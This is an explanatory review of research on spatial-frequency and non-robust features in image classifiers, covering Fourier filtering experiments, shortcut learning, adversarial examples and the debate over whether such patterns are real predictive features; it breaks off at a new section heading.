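# High-frequency and imperceptible predictive features in image models

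## Background: spatial frequency, features and small perturbations

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Some of the patterns they rely on are hard or impossible for people to see, including very faint fine detail and patterns that a tiny change to the pixels can erase or replace. These patterns can still predict the correct label on new images. Researchers disagree about what that means, and their debate uses terms from signal processing and from the study of attacks on classifiers.

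### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, and a colour image is three such grids. Any such grid is a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes that run across the whole image. Each wave has a direction, a spacing, a strength and a starting point. Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour changes across the image. Broad shading is low frequency, while hair, grain and sharp edges need high frequencies.

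The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds the strength and starting point of every wave. Take an image $X$ that is $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, and let $X_{a,b}$ be the brightness in row $a$ and column $b$, counting from zero. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, obtain the wave with $u$ cycles down the image and $v$ cycles across it from a sum over all the pixels:

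$$\mathcal{F}(X)_{u,v} = (HW)^{-1/2} \sum_{a,b} X_{a,b}\, \exp\!\big(-2\pi j\,(ua/H + vb/W)\big), \quad \text{where } j^2=-1.$$

Each entry of the result is a complex number that describes one wave. Its magnitude is the wave's amplitude, its squared magnitude is the wave's power, and its angle determines where the stripes begin. The inverse transform adds the waves together to recover the original pixels, so no information is lost.

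The entry at $u=v=0$ represents the average brightness of the image. Researchers usually shift the grid of coefficients so that this entry is in the middle. In this centred spectrum, an entry's distance from the middle gives its frequency. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels. The finest horizontal wave an image of this size can hold has 16 cycles and alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next.

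The centred layout makes filtering simple. Let $M_r$ be a circular mask that equals 1 within distance $r$ of the middle and 0 everywhere else. Then

$$x_l = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(x)\circ M_r\big), \qquad x_h = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(x)\circ (1-M_r)\big),$$

where $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The low-pass filter gives $x_l$, the high-pass filter gives $x_h$, and the two add up to the original image. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split images in this way.

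The radius is a free choice, so "high frequency" has no fixed meaning. On a 32-pixel image, $r=4$ keeps 49 of the 1,024 coefficients and $r=12$ keeps 441. Jo and Bengio chose $r=11$ for CIFAR-10 and $r=4.25$ for a set of house-number photographs, so that people could still recognise what the filtered images showed. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used a square filter instead of a circular one. Cutoffs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

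### How faint the fine detail is

In photographs of natural scenes, coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six scenes from England and Greece and found that amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is spatial frequency, so power falls roughly as $1/f^2$. On average, a wave with 16 cycles across the picture has about 1/16 of the amplitude and 1/256 of the power of a wave with one cycle.

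Later measurements mostly agree. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, reviewed the literature and found exponents typically near 2. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, cite an exponent of 1.81 for a well-known set of photographs from a park in New Jersey. The law is a rough average, and Field gave the night sky and a field of grass as exceptions. It can also break down at the finest scales. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies, but attributes the shape of the spectrum at high frequencies to camera calibration, optical blur and later processing. So the finest detail in a photograph depends partly on the equipment and software that produced it.

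Under the power law, each fine wave carries little energy, but fine detail as a whole can carry much more because there are far more fine waves than coarse ones. Field showed that under an exact inverse-square law, every octave (every doubling of frequency) holds the same total energy. On a 32-pixel image, the band from 8 to 16 cycles would then hold as much energy as the band from 1 to 2 cycles, but spread over some 600 coefficients instead of about ten. Each piece of fine detail is therefore faint, and Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values before readers could see what a severe high-pass filter leaves behind.

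### What training rewards

In this literature a feature is a function that turns an image into a number which a classifier can use, and a useful feature is one whose number correlates with the correct label. Training decides which features a network ends up computing. A loss function $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on image $x$ with correct label $y$. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to bring down the average loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

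$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

People affect this expression only through the labels. A cue lowers the loss to the extent that it helps to predict $y$, whether or not anyone can see it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a tail or a pair of ears as "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

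Wang and colleagues suppose that people label an image from its low-frequency part $x_l$ alone, while the network receives both $x_l$ and the high-frequency part $x_h$. If $x_h$ correlates with the labels, a network that minimises the loss may come to depend on it, and its behaviour will look strange to the people who supplied the labels. They distinguish this from overfitting, in which a network memorises quirks of individual training images and then does badly on new ones. A high-frequency pattern that accompanies trucks in both training and test images is a regularity of the data, so a network that learns it is not overfitting.

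Even when the training objective does not favour any type of cue, the network's architecture, the optimisation method and the choice of training images all affect which cues the network learns and how early. Wang and colleagues observed that networks learn low-frequency content first. They conjecture that because people organised and labelled the datasets, low-frequency content is the best predictor of the label early in training.

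### Shortcuts

A cue that lowers the loss can still be the wrong one to use. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same collection process as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on in-distribution data but fails under other conditions that the task was meant to cover.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape or by the number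 of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have fitted the training images equally well, so the images alone did not determine which rule was intended.

Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from real photographs. A classifier may recognise cows on grass and fail on a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues listed high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to people among the shortcut opportunities in image data. Later work uses the term "frequency shortcut" when a small set of frequencies is enough for a model to assign images to a class. Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on a judgement about what the task was for, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

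### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest perturbation to an image $x$ that made the network output a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded for every image they tried, and in one demonstration a network labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

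A perturbation's size alone does not explain why it causes errors. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero. The researchers also found that adversarial examples often transferred, meaning that an example made for one network fooled another trained separately, even on different images.

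Researchers usually limit a perturbation $\delta$ by one of two measures of size:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean distance. An $L_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an $L_2$ norm of about 1.74.

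Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, then moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With the CIFAR-10 numbers, that is about $96m$, whereas changing one typical input by the same amount shifts the output by only $0.03m$. They argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply.

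Projected gradient descent, the standard way to find strong perturbations, repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. After each step it brings the image back to the nearest point within the size limit.

The main defence builds this attack into training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state adversarial training as a min-max problem over a set $S$ of allowed perturbations:

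$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging perturbation of each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. In practice, one runs projected gradient descent on each batch of training images, then trains the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels. This produces a robust model, whereas a standard model is trained only on ordinary images. A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label under every perturbation in $S$, and non-robust if some perturbation in $S$ can destroy or reverse the correlation.

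Everything here depends on $S$, the set of allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues wanted $S$ to capture which images look alike to people. They used the $L_\infty$ limit as a workable substitute and left better measures of perceptual similarity to future work.

### High-frequency, non-robust and imperceptible

High-frequency, non-robust and imperceptible are different properties, though discussions of these patterns often treat them as one. Whether a pattern is high-frequency depends only on the pattern and the chosen cutoff. Whether a feature is non-robust depends on how it relates to the labels under a given set of allowed perturbations. A pattern is imperceptible if people do not notice it under stated viewing conditions.

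The three are easily conflated because single fine waves are faint in natural images, faint things are hard to see, and a small perturbation can overwrite them. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image. This simplification is reasonable for some cutoffs and poor for others. With $r=4$ on a 32-pixel image, the "high-frequency" part contains 95% of the coefficients and includes visible edges.

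Two hypothetical examples show that these properties can occur separately. In the first, every picture of one class contains a grating of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide. The grating has the highest horizontal frequency the image can hold, yet it is clearly visible on a screen that shows the pixels large enough. It is also robust, because a perturbation of 8/255 that lightens the black columns and darkens the white ones only reduces the contrast from 255 brightness steps to 239.

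Suppose someone gives every photograph in a collection the same average brightness, then adds one step, 1/255, to every pixel of the cat pictures. This is the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store, and no viewer would notice it. Average brightness now identifies the cat pictures, and it is the component at frequency zero, the lowest spatial frequency. The feature is non-robust because subtracting the same step removes it.

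Non-robust features can also be visible. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked digit classifiers with pixel changes of up to a quarter of the full brightness range. People can see changes of that size and still read the digits. Under that limit, a feature counts as non-robust even if it takes a change that large to flip it and people can easily see it.

Experimental evidence also suggests that frequency does not determine robustness in trained networks. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations of a standard model contain mostly high frequencies, relative to natural images, but that after adversarial training the perturbations shift towards low frequencies. The weaknesses that remain in a robust model are therefore poorly described as sensitivity to fine detail.

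### Four views

Researchers who accept most of these facts interpret them in four ways. Ilyas and colleagues hold that the patterns which adversarial perturbations alter are real features of the data that help to classify new images correctly. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accept this for many adversarial examples but argue that others are "adversarial bugs", defects of one particular trained model that match nothing predictive in the data. Jo and Bengio see the patterns as shortcuts, superficial cues that training and test images share and that let a network score well without learning what the objects are. On the fourth view, any pattern that reliably predicts the label is legitimate signal, and people's inability to see it is a fact about human eyesight, not an objection to using it.

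## How accurately networks classify low-pass and high-pass filtered images

Supporters of all four views accept the same basic measurements. Researchers remove some frequencies from a set of images and count how many a network still classifies correctly. They can filter the training images, the test images or both, and the accuracy means something different in each case.

Filtering both the training and test images shows how well the remaining frequencies predict the labels. Filtering only the test images shows how accurate an ordinary network is without part of its usual input. Filtering only the training images shows whether rules learned from one band of frequencies still work on complete images. These tests can rank the frequencies differently. On CIFAR-10, with the same cutoff, fine detail looks far more useful than coarse shading when researchers filter only the test images, and far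 less useful when they filter only the training images.

### Filtering both training and test images

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on severely filtered versions of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 reached 76% accuracy on unfiltered images, and random guessing would reach 0.1%. A network trained on photographs that a low-pass filter had reduced to blobs of colour classified over 30% of the test images correctly. A network trained on high-pass images that are nearly invisible to people reached about 50%.

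Neither result would be possible if the band were unrelated to the labels, because the network received nothing else. This design is therefore the most direct test of whether a band contains information about the labels. The accuracy is a lower limit, since another network might extract more from the same images. It is weak evidence of what ordinary networks use, because they receive all frequencies at once and may ignore a useful band.

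Different frequency bands carry much of the same information, so the 30% and 50% accuracies are not shares of a total. Yin and colleagues still got 71% on ImageNet with a milder low-pass filter, which kept only 4% of the Fourier coefficients of a 224-pixel image. On CIFAR-10, a filter that kept 22% of the coefficients reduced accuracy from 96% to 92%. A sharp edge contains waves of many frequencies, so a high-pass image keeps faint outlines of objects as well as fine texture. The network could have used either, so the 50% doesn't mean that it recognised something people can't see.

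*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to pictures from text-to-image generators. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on generated pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, tested it on real photographs, and compared it with a network trained on real photographs. The high frequencies of the generated pictures were a worse substitute for those of real photographs than the low frequencies were. This fits with Yin and colleagues' result that the fine detail of real photographs carries information about the class. The generators reproduced that detail poorly.

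### Filtering only the test images

Jo and Bengio made two filtered versions of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN, the set of house-number photographs. One was low-pass. For the other, they deleted each Fourier coefficient with probability 0.1, drawing the pattern of deletions once and applying it to every image. They trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on each version and tested every network on all versions. The 200-layer networks had these error rates on CIFAR-10:

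| Training images | Normal test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The paper's best-known figure, a gap of up to 28 percentage points, comes from the networks trained on randomly filtered images. For normally trained networks, the largest gap was 20 points with 92 layers and 18 points with 200 layers, so more than doubling the depth made little difference. The gap was smaller on the house numbers, where the normally trained 200-layer network's error rate rose from 1.9% to 8.3%.

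Training on all three versions together reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 to about 2 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal images. Jo and Bengio doubted that this solved the underlying problem. They took the original gap as evidence that networks rely on superficial cues, because people recognise the objects in every version. They thought training on more versions probably adds only a superficial tolerance to those filters, much as adversarial training protects a network only against the kinds of perturbation it was trained on.

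### Why a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret

The rise in error from 5.2% to 23.4% overstates how much predictive information the high frequencies held. In Jo and Bengio's table, a network trained on low-pass images made only 7.1% errors on them, so removing the high frequencies added only about 2 points of error when the network was trained without them. The other 16 points arose because the normally trained network had not seen low-pass images in training.

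A second check used a random filter, which removes components at random, equally across all frequencies, so no band is lost entirely. This filter still doubled the error rate of the normally trained network, but training on randomly filtered images brought it back down to 5.9%.

Filtered images differ from a network's training images in several ways. A high-pass filter removes the average brightness and most of the contrast, which leaves pixel values in a much narrower range. A low-pass filter with a sharp cutoff adds ringing, a series of ripples that run parallel to each edge. This happens because an edge is a sum of waves that cancel on either side of it, and without the finest waves the cancellation is incomplete. The first ripple overshoots by roughly 9% of the difference in brightness across the edge, however high the cutoff. At Jo and Bengio's cutoff for CIFAR-10, the ripples would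 be about three pixels apart. They noticed artefacts in their filtered images, but thought that these hardly affected how well people could recognise the objects.

Filtering an image can lower a network's accuracy even if the filter removes nothing that predicts the label. For example, if a camera added the same faint grid to every photograph, the grid would not help predict the label. A network trained on these photographs could still fail when a filter removes the grid, because all its weights were adjusted with the grid present.

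If a normally trained network classifies high-pass images far above chance, it must have learned to use class information in those frequencies, because it never trained on high-pass images. Wang and colleagues published eight CIFAR-10 test images that their ResNet-18 classified correctly both in the original form and after high-pass filtering with the cutoff at $r=12$. The network misclassified the low-pass version of each image, although it looks almost identical to the original.

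Wang and colleagues selected these eight images, so the images show that such cases exist but not how common they are. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (Lin, Gao and Sang, 2022) reports accuracy on the whole test set. At the same cutoff, a normally trained ResNet-18 classified 83% of the low-pass images and 24% of the high-pass images correctly. For that network, images like the eight can make up at most 17% of the test set, because the network has to misclassify the low-pass version.

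Wang and colleagues also tested whether removing any kind of faint detail would have the same effect. They split images using singular value decomposition instead of frequency. This method writes an image as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, which let them separate the strong patterns from the weak ones. Far fewer images behaved like the eight images under this split, so they concluded that the network was using something more specific than random noise.

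They repeated the test on object detection, in which a network has to locate objects as well as name them. Their detector's mean average precision, the usual score for this task, was 35.6% on normal photographs, 27.5% on low-pass versions and 10.7% on high-pass versions. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 photographs, the detector recognised some objects better after low-pass filtering, for no reason that people could see. A low-pass filter adds no information about the objects, so the original fine detail must sometimes have misled the detector.

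### Filtering only the training images

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on either low-pass or high-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images and tested it on normal images. The networks reached between 94% and 99% accuracy on their filtered training images. The last two columns below show their accuracy on normal test images. The two columns before them show the results of Lin and colleagues, who used the same dataset, cutoffs and type of network but filtered only the test images. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

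| Cutoff $r$ | Normal training, low-pass test | Normal training, high-pass test | Low-pass training, normal test | High-pass training, normal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 84% | 62% | 20% |
| 8 | 34% | 45% | 72% | 9% |
| 12 | 83% | 24% | 75% | 10% |
| 16 | 92% | 10% | 77% | 13% |

At $r=4$ the two experiments give opposite results. A network trained on normal images classifies the high-pass part far more accurately than the low-pass part, by 84% to 16%. A network trained on only one part and tested on normal images does far better when trained on the low-pass part, by 62% to 20%. Both results can hold because the 49 coefficients inside $r=4$ contain enough information for a network to learn to classify most normal images, but a network trained on sharp images cannot make use of such a blurred one.

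Wang and colleagues took their results as evidence that low frequencies are much more "generalizable" than high ones. Their low-pass results support this fairly well. A network trained on low-pass images at $r=16$ classified 77% of normal images correctly, compared with 86% for a network trained the same way on normal images.

The high-pass results are weaker evidence. At $r=12$ accuracy was 10%, which is chance, but that does not show that frequencies above the cutoff lack information. The training images had no low frequencies, but the test images did, and these were much stronger than the fine detail the network had learned to use. Wang and colleagues had also rescaled the filtered training images to the normal range of pixel values, which amplified the fine detail in training but not in the test images.

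Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the low frequencies instead of deleting them. They combined the high frequencies of each CIFAR-10 training image with the low frequencies of an image from another class, and kept the first image's label. To a person, the combined image looked like the other class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified 64% of high-pass test images correctly at $r=12$, against 16% for a normally trained ResNet-50. The frequencies above $r=12$ therefore predict the class on CIFAR-10, but a normally trained network leaves most of that information unused. At $r=16$, where only the corners of the spectrum remain, both networks scored about 11%.

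*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a similar substitution on STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes. One version kept each image's low frequencies and took the high ones from another training image chosen at random, and a second version did the reverse. ResNet-18 reached high training accuracy on both, but it generalized poorly to validation images when it learned from high frequencies alone, and better when it learned from low frequencies. Wang and colleagues' ranking of the two bands is therefore probably right, but their figure of 10% greatly understates what the high frequencies contain.

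### The preference for low and middle frequencies

Lin and colleagues' results also indicate which frequencies matter most to a normally trained network's accuracy. On low-pass images, accuracy rises from 34% to 83% when the cutoff increases from 8 to 12 cycles. On high-pass images, it falls from 84% to 45% when the cutoff increases from 4 to 8 cycles. For CIFAR-10, the most important frequencies are therefore roughly 4 to 12 cycles per image width, or about three to eight pixels per cycle. Detail of that size is easy to see on an enlarged image.

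One objection to all these comparisons is that the cutoffs are arbitrary. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, divided the spectrum into bands with equal total amplitude and removed one band at a time from the test images. They used five bands for CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, and ten for two sets of larger images, one of faces and one of ImageNet animals in nine groups. They repeated the test with three families of network.

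The results depended mainly on the dataset. Accuracy fell most on CIFAR-10 when the third or fourth of the five bands was removed, and on the house numbers when the second or third was removed. On the animals and faces, the lower bands tended to matter most. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' result on a similar set of animal photographs, where a normally trained ResNet-50 kept 79% accuracy with a cutoff of 32 cycles and 92% with a cutoff of 128. The type of network changed the size of the effect but barely changed the pattern across bands, and network depth had little influence.

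Abello and colleagues then divided each fall in accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels. By this measure, middle and higher frequencies mattered more on every dataset. The measure partly favours higher frequencies, because a high band spreads the same total amplitude over many faint waves, so removing it changes the pixels less. The researchers found no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias and suggested that "mid-frequency" would be a better name for what they saw. They filtered only the test images, so the networks' unfamiliarity with filtered images may account for part of every fall in accuracy.

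Researchers have proposed two explanations for why networks learn low frequencies first. Wang and colleagues conjecture that low frequencies predict the labels best. In support, they showed that a network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which no frequency can predict, no longer favoured low frequencies. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) argue from theory and experiments that convolutional networks are sensitive to low frequencies because natural images have most of their power at those frequencies.

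Lin and colleagues found evidence that strength and predictiveness affect different stages of learning. During training, they tracked which image frequencies most influenced the loss. These were low at first and shifted to high within about 20 passes through the data. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 passes, before high frequencies became the most influential. When they trained on images with misleading low frequencies, the network still used those frequencies first.

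They also made two versions of CIFAR-10 with extra energy at high frequencies. One used the same pattern for every class, and the other used a different pattern for each class. Early learning was similar on both versions and followed the distribution of energy, but the final networks differed. At $r=12$, the network trained with class-specific patterns classified 68% of high-pass images correctly, compared with 16% for the network trained with the common pattern and 27% for one trained on the original images. It thus seems that a frequency band's energy determines how soon a network starts to use it, and its relation to the labels determines how much the final network uses it.

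### Measurements on recent models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks trained on a single dataset, but many current systems start from a large pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and add a small classifier on top. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) tested four such encoders on high-pass images, with everything below 32 cycles per image removed. They left the encoders unchanged, trained a linear classifier on 16 filtered images per class, and tested it on other filtered images.

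Average accuracy on high-pass filtered images across 11 datasets was 56% with DINOv3 and 50% with DINOv2, which were trained on images without captions. It was 45% with SigLIP and 37% with CLIP, which were trained to match images with text. Each encoder kept between 49% and 65% of its accuracy on normal images. The encoders never trained on filtered images, so they must have learned to use the remaining frequencies from ordinary ones. However, the test is much milder than Yin and colleagues' severe high-pass filter, because it removes only about 6% of the coefficients of a 224-pixel image and leaves visible edges in place.

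Removing some frequency bands alters an image more than removing others, which weakens earlier comparisons between bands. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by testing models that take both images and text as input with filters that change the pixels by the same amount whichever band they weaken. A separate test measures the faintest pattern a model can detect at each frequency. In two models of one family, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell most when the filter weakened the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive, which were in the middle range for both.

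Removing high frequencies can also make a model's mistakes more like people's. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test images before giving them to a large CLIP model trained on normal pictures. They measured error consistency, which is 0 if a model and a person err on the same images only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they err on exactly the same images. Blurring raised it from 0.28 to 0.37. The model's unfamiliarity with blurred images would not obviously make its errors more like people's, so some of the original disagreement probably came from fine detail that the model used and people did not. Part of the gain could also come from the model's overall accuracy moving closer to people's, which affects error consistency too.

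The preference for low frequencies can reduce accuracy. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. Normally trained networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the training and test images and retrained the networks, accuracy rose by up to 10%. The filtered images held less information than the originals, so the gain must have come from the networks learning to use texture better without the coarse shading.

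The useful frequencies in these tasks were visible. For fabrics, the best result came from deleting the lowest 17 of 447 groups of coefficients, which describe waves of at most about eight cycles across the picture. On CIFAR-10, the best such filter raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, little more than the variation between training runs. CIFAR-10, which much of the earlier work relied on, is therefore a poor guide to which frequencies matter in tasks like these.

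## The view that adversarial examples reflect useful features of the data

Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial examples as training data to isolate the patterns that a small perturbation can flip. Filters, which separate patterns by frequency, cannot isolate them. The researchers built sets of images that look mislabelled to people. New networks trained on these sets classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

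Until then, researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations that arise from the high dimensionality of images or from chance fluctuations in the training data. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same six researchers' reply to comments on the paper, describes a simple version of that account. In this version, a network gives a large weight to some pattern unrelated to the classes in natural images, and an attacker changes the output by adding a little of that pattern. If adversarial perturbations contain only such patterns, a second network that learns from them should do no better than chance on ordinary images, but it should do better if they contain features that help to classify images.

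### Definitions of useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a problem with two classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. They shift and scale each feature $f$ so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so $\rho$ measures how well the two agree on average. With this scaling, $\rho$ cannot exceed 1.

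A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\inf$ is the lowest value any allowed perturbation can produce. A robust feature meets this condition for some $\gamma>0$. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. Its average under attack is therefore negative, so an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

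A classifier in this framework adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and takes the sign of the total:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\Big).$$

The standard loss depends only on how well this total agrees with the label, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

### Many weak cues that add up to a strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already described a kind of data in which an accurate classifier has to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent pixel values, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. Each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.05 in one class and $-0.05$ in the other. Guessing the class from the sign of a single value is right only 52% of the time.

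Averaging all the values cancels most of the noise. The average still has mean $0.05y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.018$. The mean lies about 2.8 standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the correct class about 99.7% of the time.

If an attacker moves every value by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation, toward the opposite class, the mean of the average becomes $-0.05y$ and accuracy falls to about 0.3%. After rescaling to unit variance, the attack changes the average's usefulness, as defined above, from 0.94 to $-0.94$.

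After the attack, the values have exactly the same distribution as ordinary values from the other class. Even a classifier that uses them perfectly will get the answer wrong, so the error doesn't come from a flaw in the classifier. The same perturbation works against any other classifier that learned to use these values, even if it was trained on separate samples. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that this might explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

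Their full model has one more value, which equals the correct label with probability $p$ and the opposite label otherwise. A small perturbation cannot flip it. With $p=0.95$, a classifier that uses only this value is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Classifiers that also use the weak values can do better on ordinary inputs, but Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most $e$, its accuracy under the attack is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$. With $p=0.95$ this limit is $19e$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data cannot change the limit, because it follows from the distribution.

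Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so averaging them would cancel far less noise than in this example. The example proves that useful non-robust features are possible, but experiments are needed to show whether photographs contain them. Tsipras and colleagues tested linear classifiers on handwritten digits and found that standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label. Training only on the more strongly correlated pixels made the classifier more robust but less accurate.

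### A dataset that makes standard training more robust

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and took the activations of its second-last layer as the features that a robust model uses. Call these activations $g(x)$. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its activations were close to $g(x)$. The result, $x_r$, solves approximately

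$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2,$$

and they gave it the label of $x$. The starting image had no systematic relation to that label, so any feature that the robust model ignores should be useless in the new set. They then trained a network on these images in the standard way. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with the activations of a standard model.

The networks had these accuracies on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, without an attack and under attacks of two sizes in the $L_2$ norm:

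| Training | No attack | $L_2$ limit 0.25 | $L_2$ limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a network that withstood many attacks. This rules out the claim that standard training, or some part of it such as the optimiser or architecture, makes networks vulnerable whatever data they learn from. The control shows that rewriting the images does not by itself create robustness. Images in the control dataset mostly resemble the random starting pictures, so they look mislabelled, but the network trained on them still reached 88% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

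Training on the robust dataset gives only part of the benefit of adversarial training. Under attack at the larger limit, it gives 22% accuracy, compared with 71% for adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the gap to generalization. Under attack at the smaller limit, the network trained on the robust dataset was 77% accurate on its own training images, 62% on new images made in the same way, and 48% on ordinary test images.

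Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an $L_\infty$ limit and found a larger gap. At 3/255, accuracy was 42% after training on the robust dataset and 83% after adversarial training. At 8/255, the figures were 2% and 62%. An 8/255 perturbation can be more than three times as large in the $L_2$ norm as the largest one in the original experiment, so the 2% does not contradict the original figures.

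A result from Crawford and colleagues weakens the claim that the robust dataset contains only robust features. They took the network trained on that dataset and used its activations to build another dataset. The new images looked more like those built from a standard model than those built from an adversarially trained one, so they concluded that standard training had found non-robust features in the robust dataset. The procedure used to make the robust dataset reduces such features but does not remove them all.

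### Training on adversarial examples with the wrong labels

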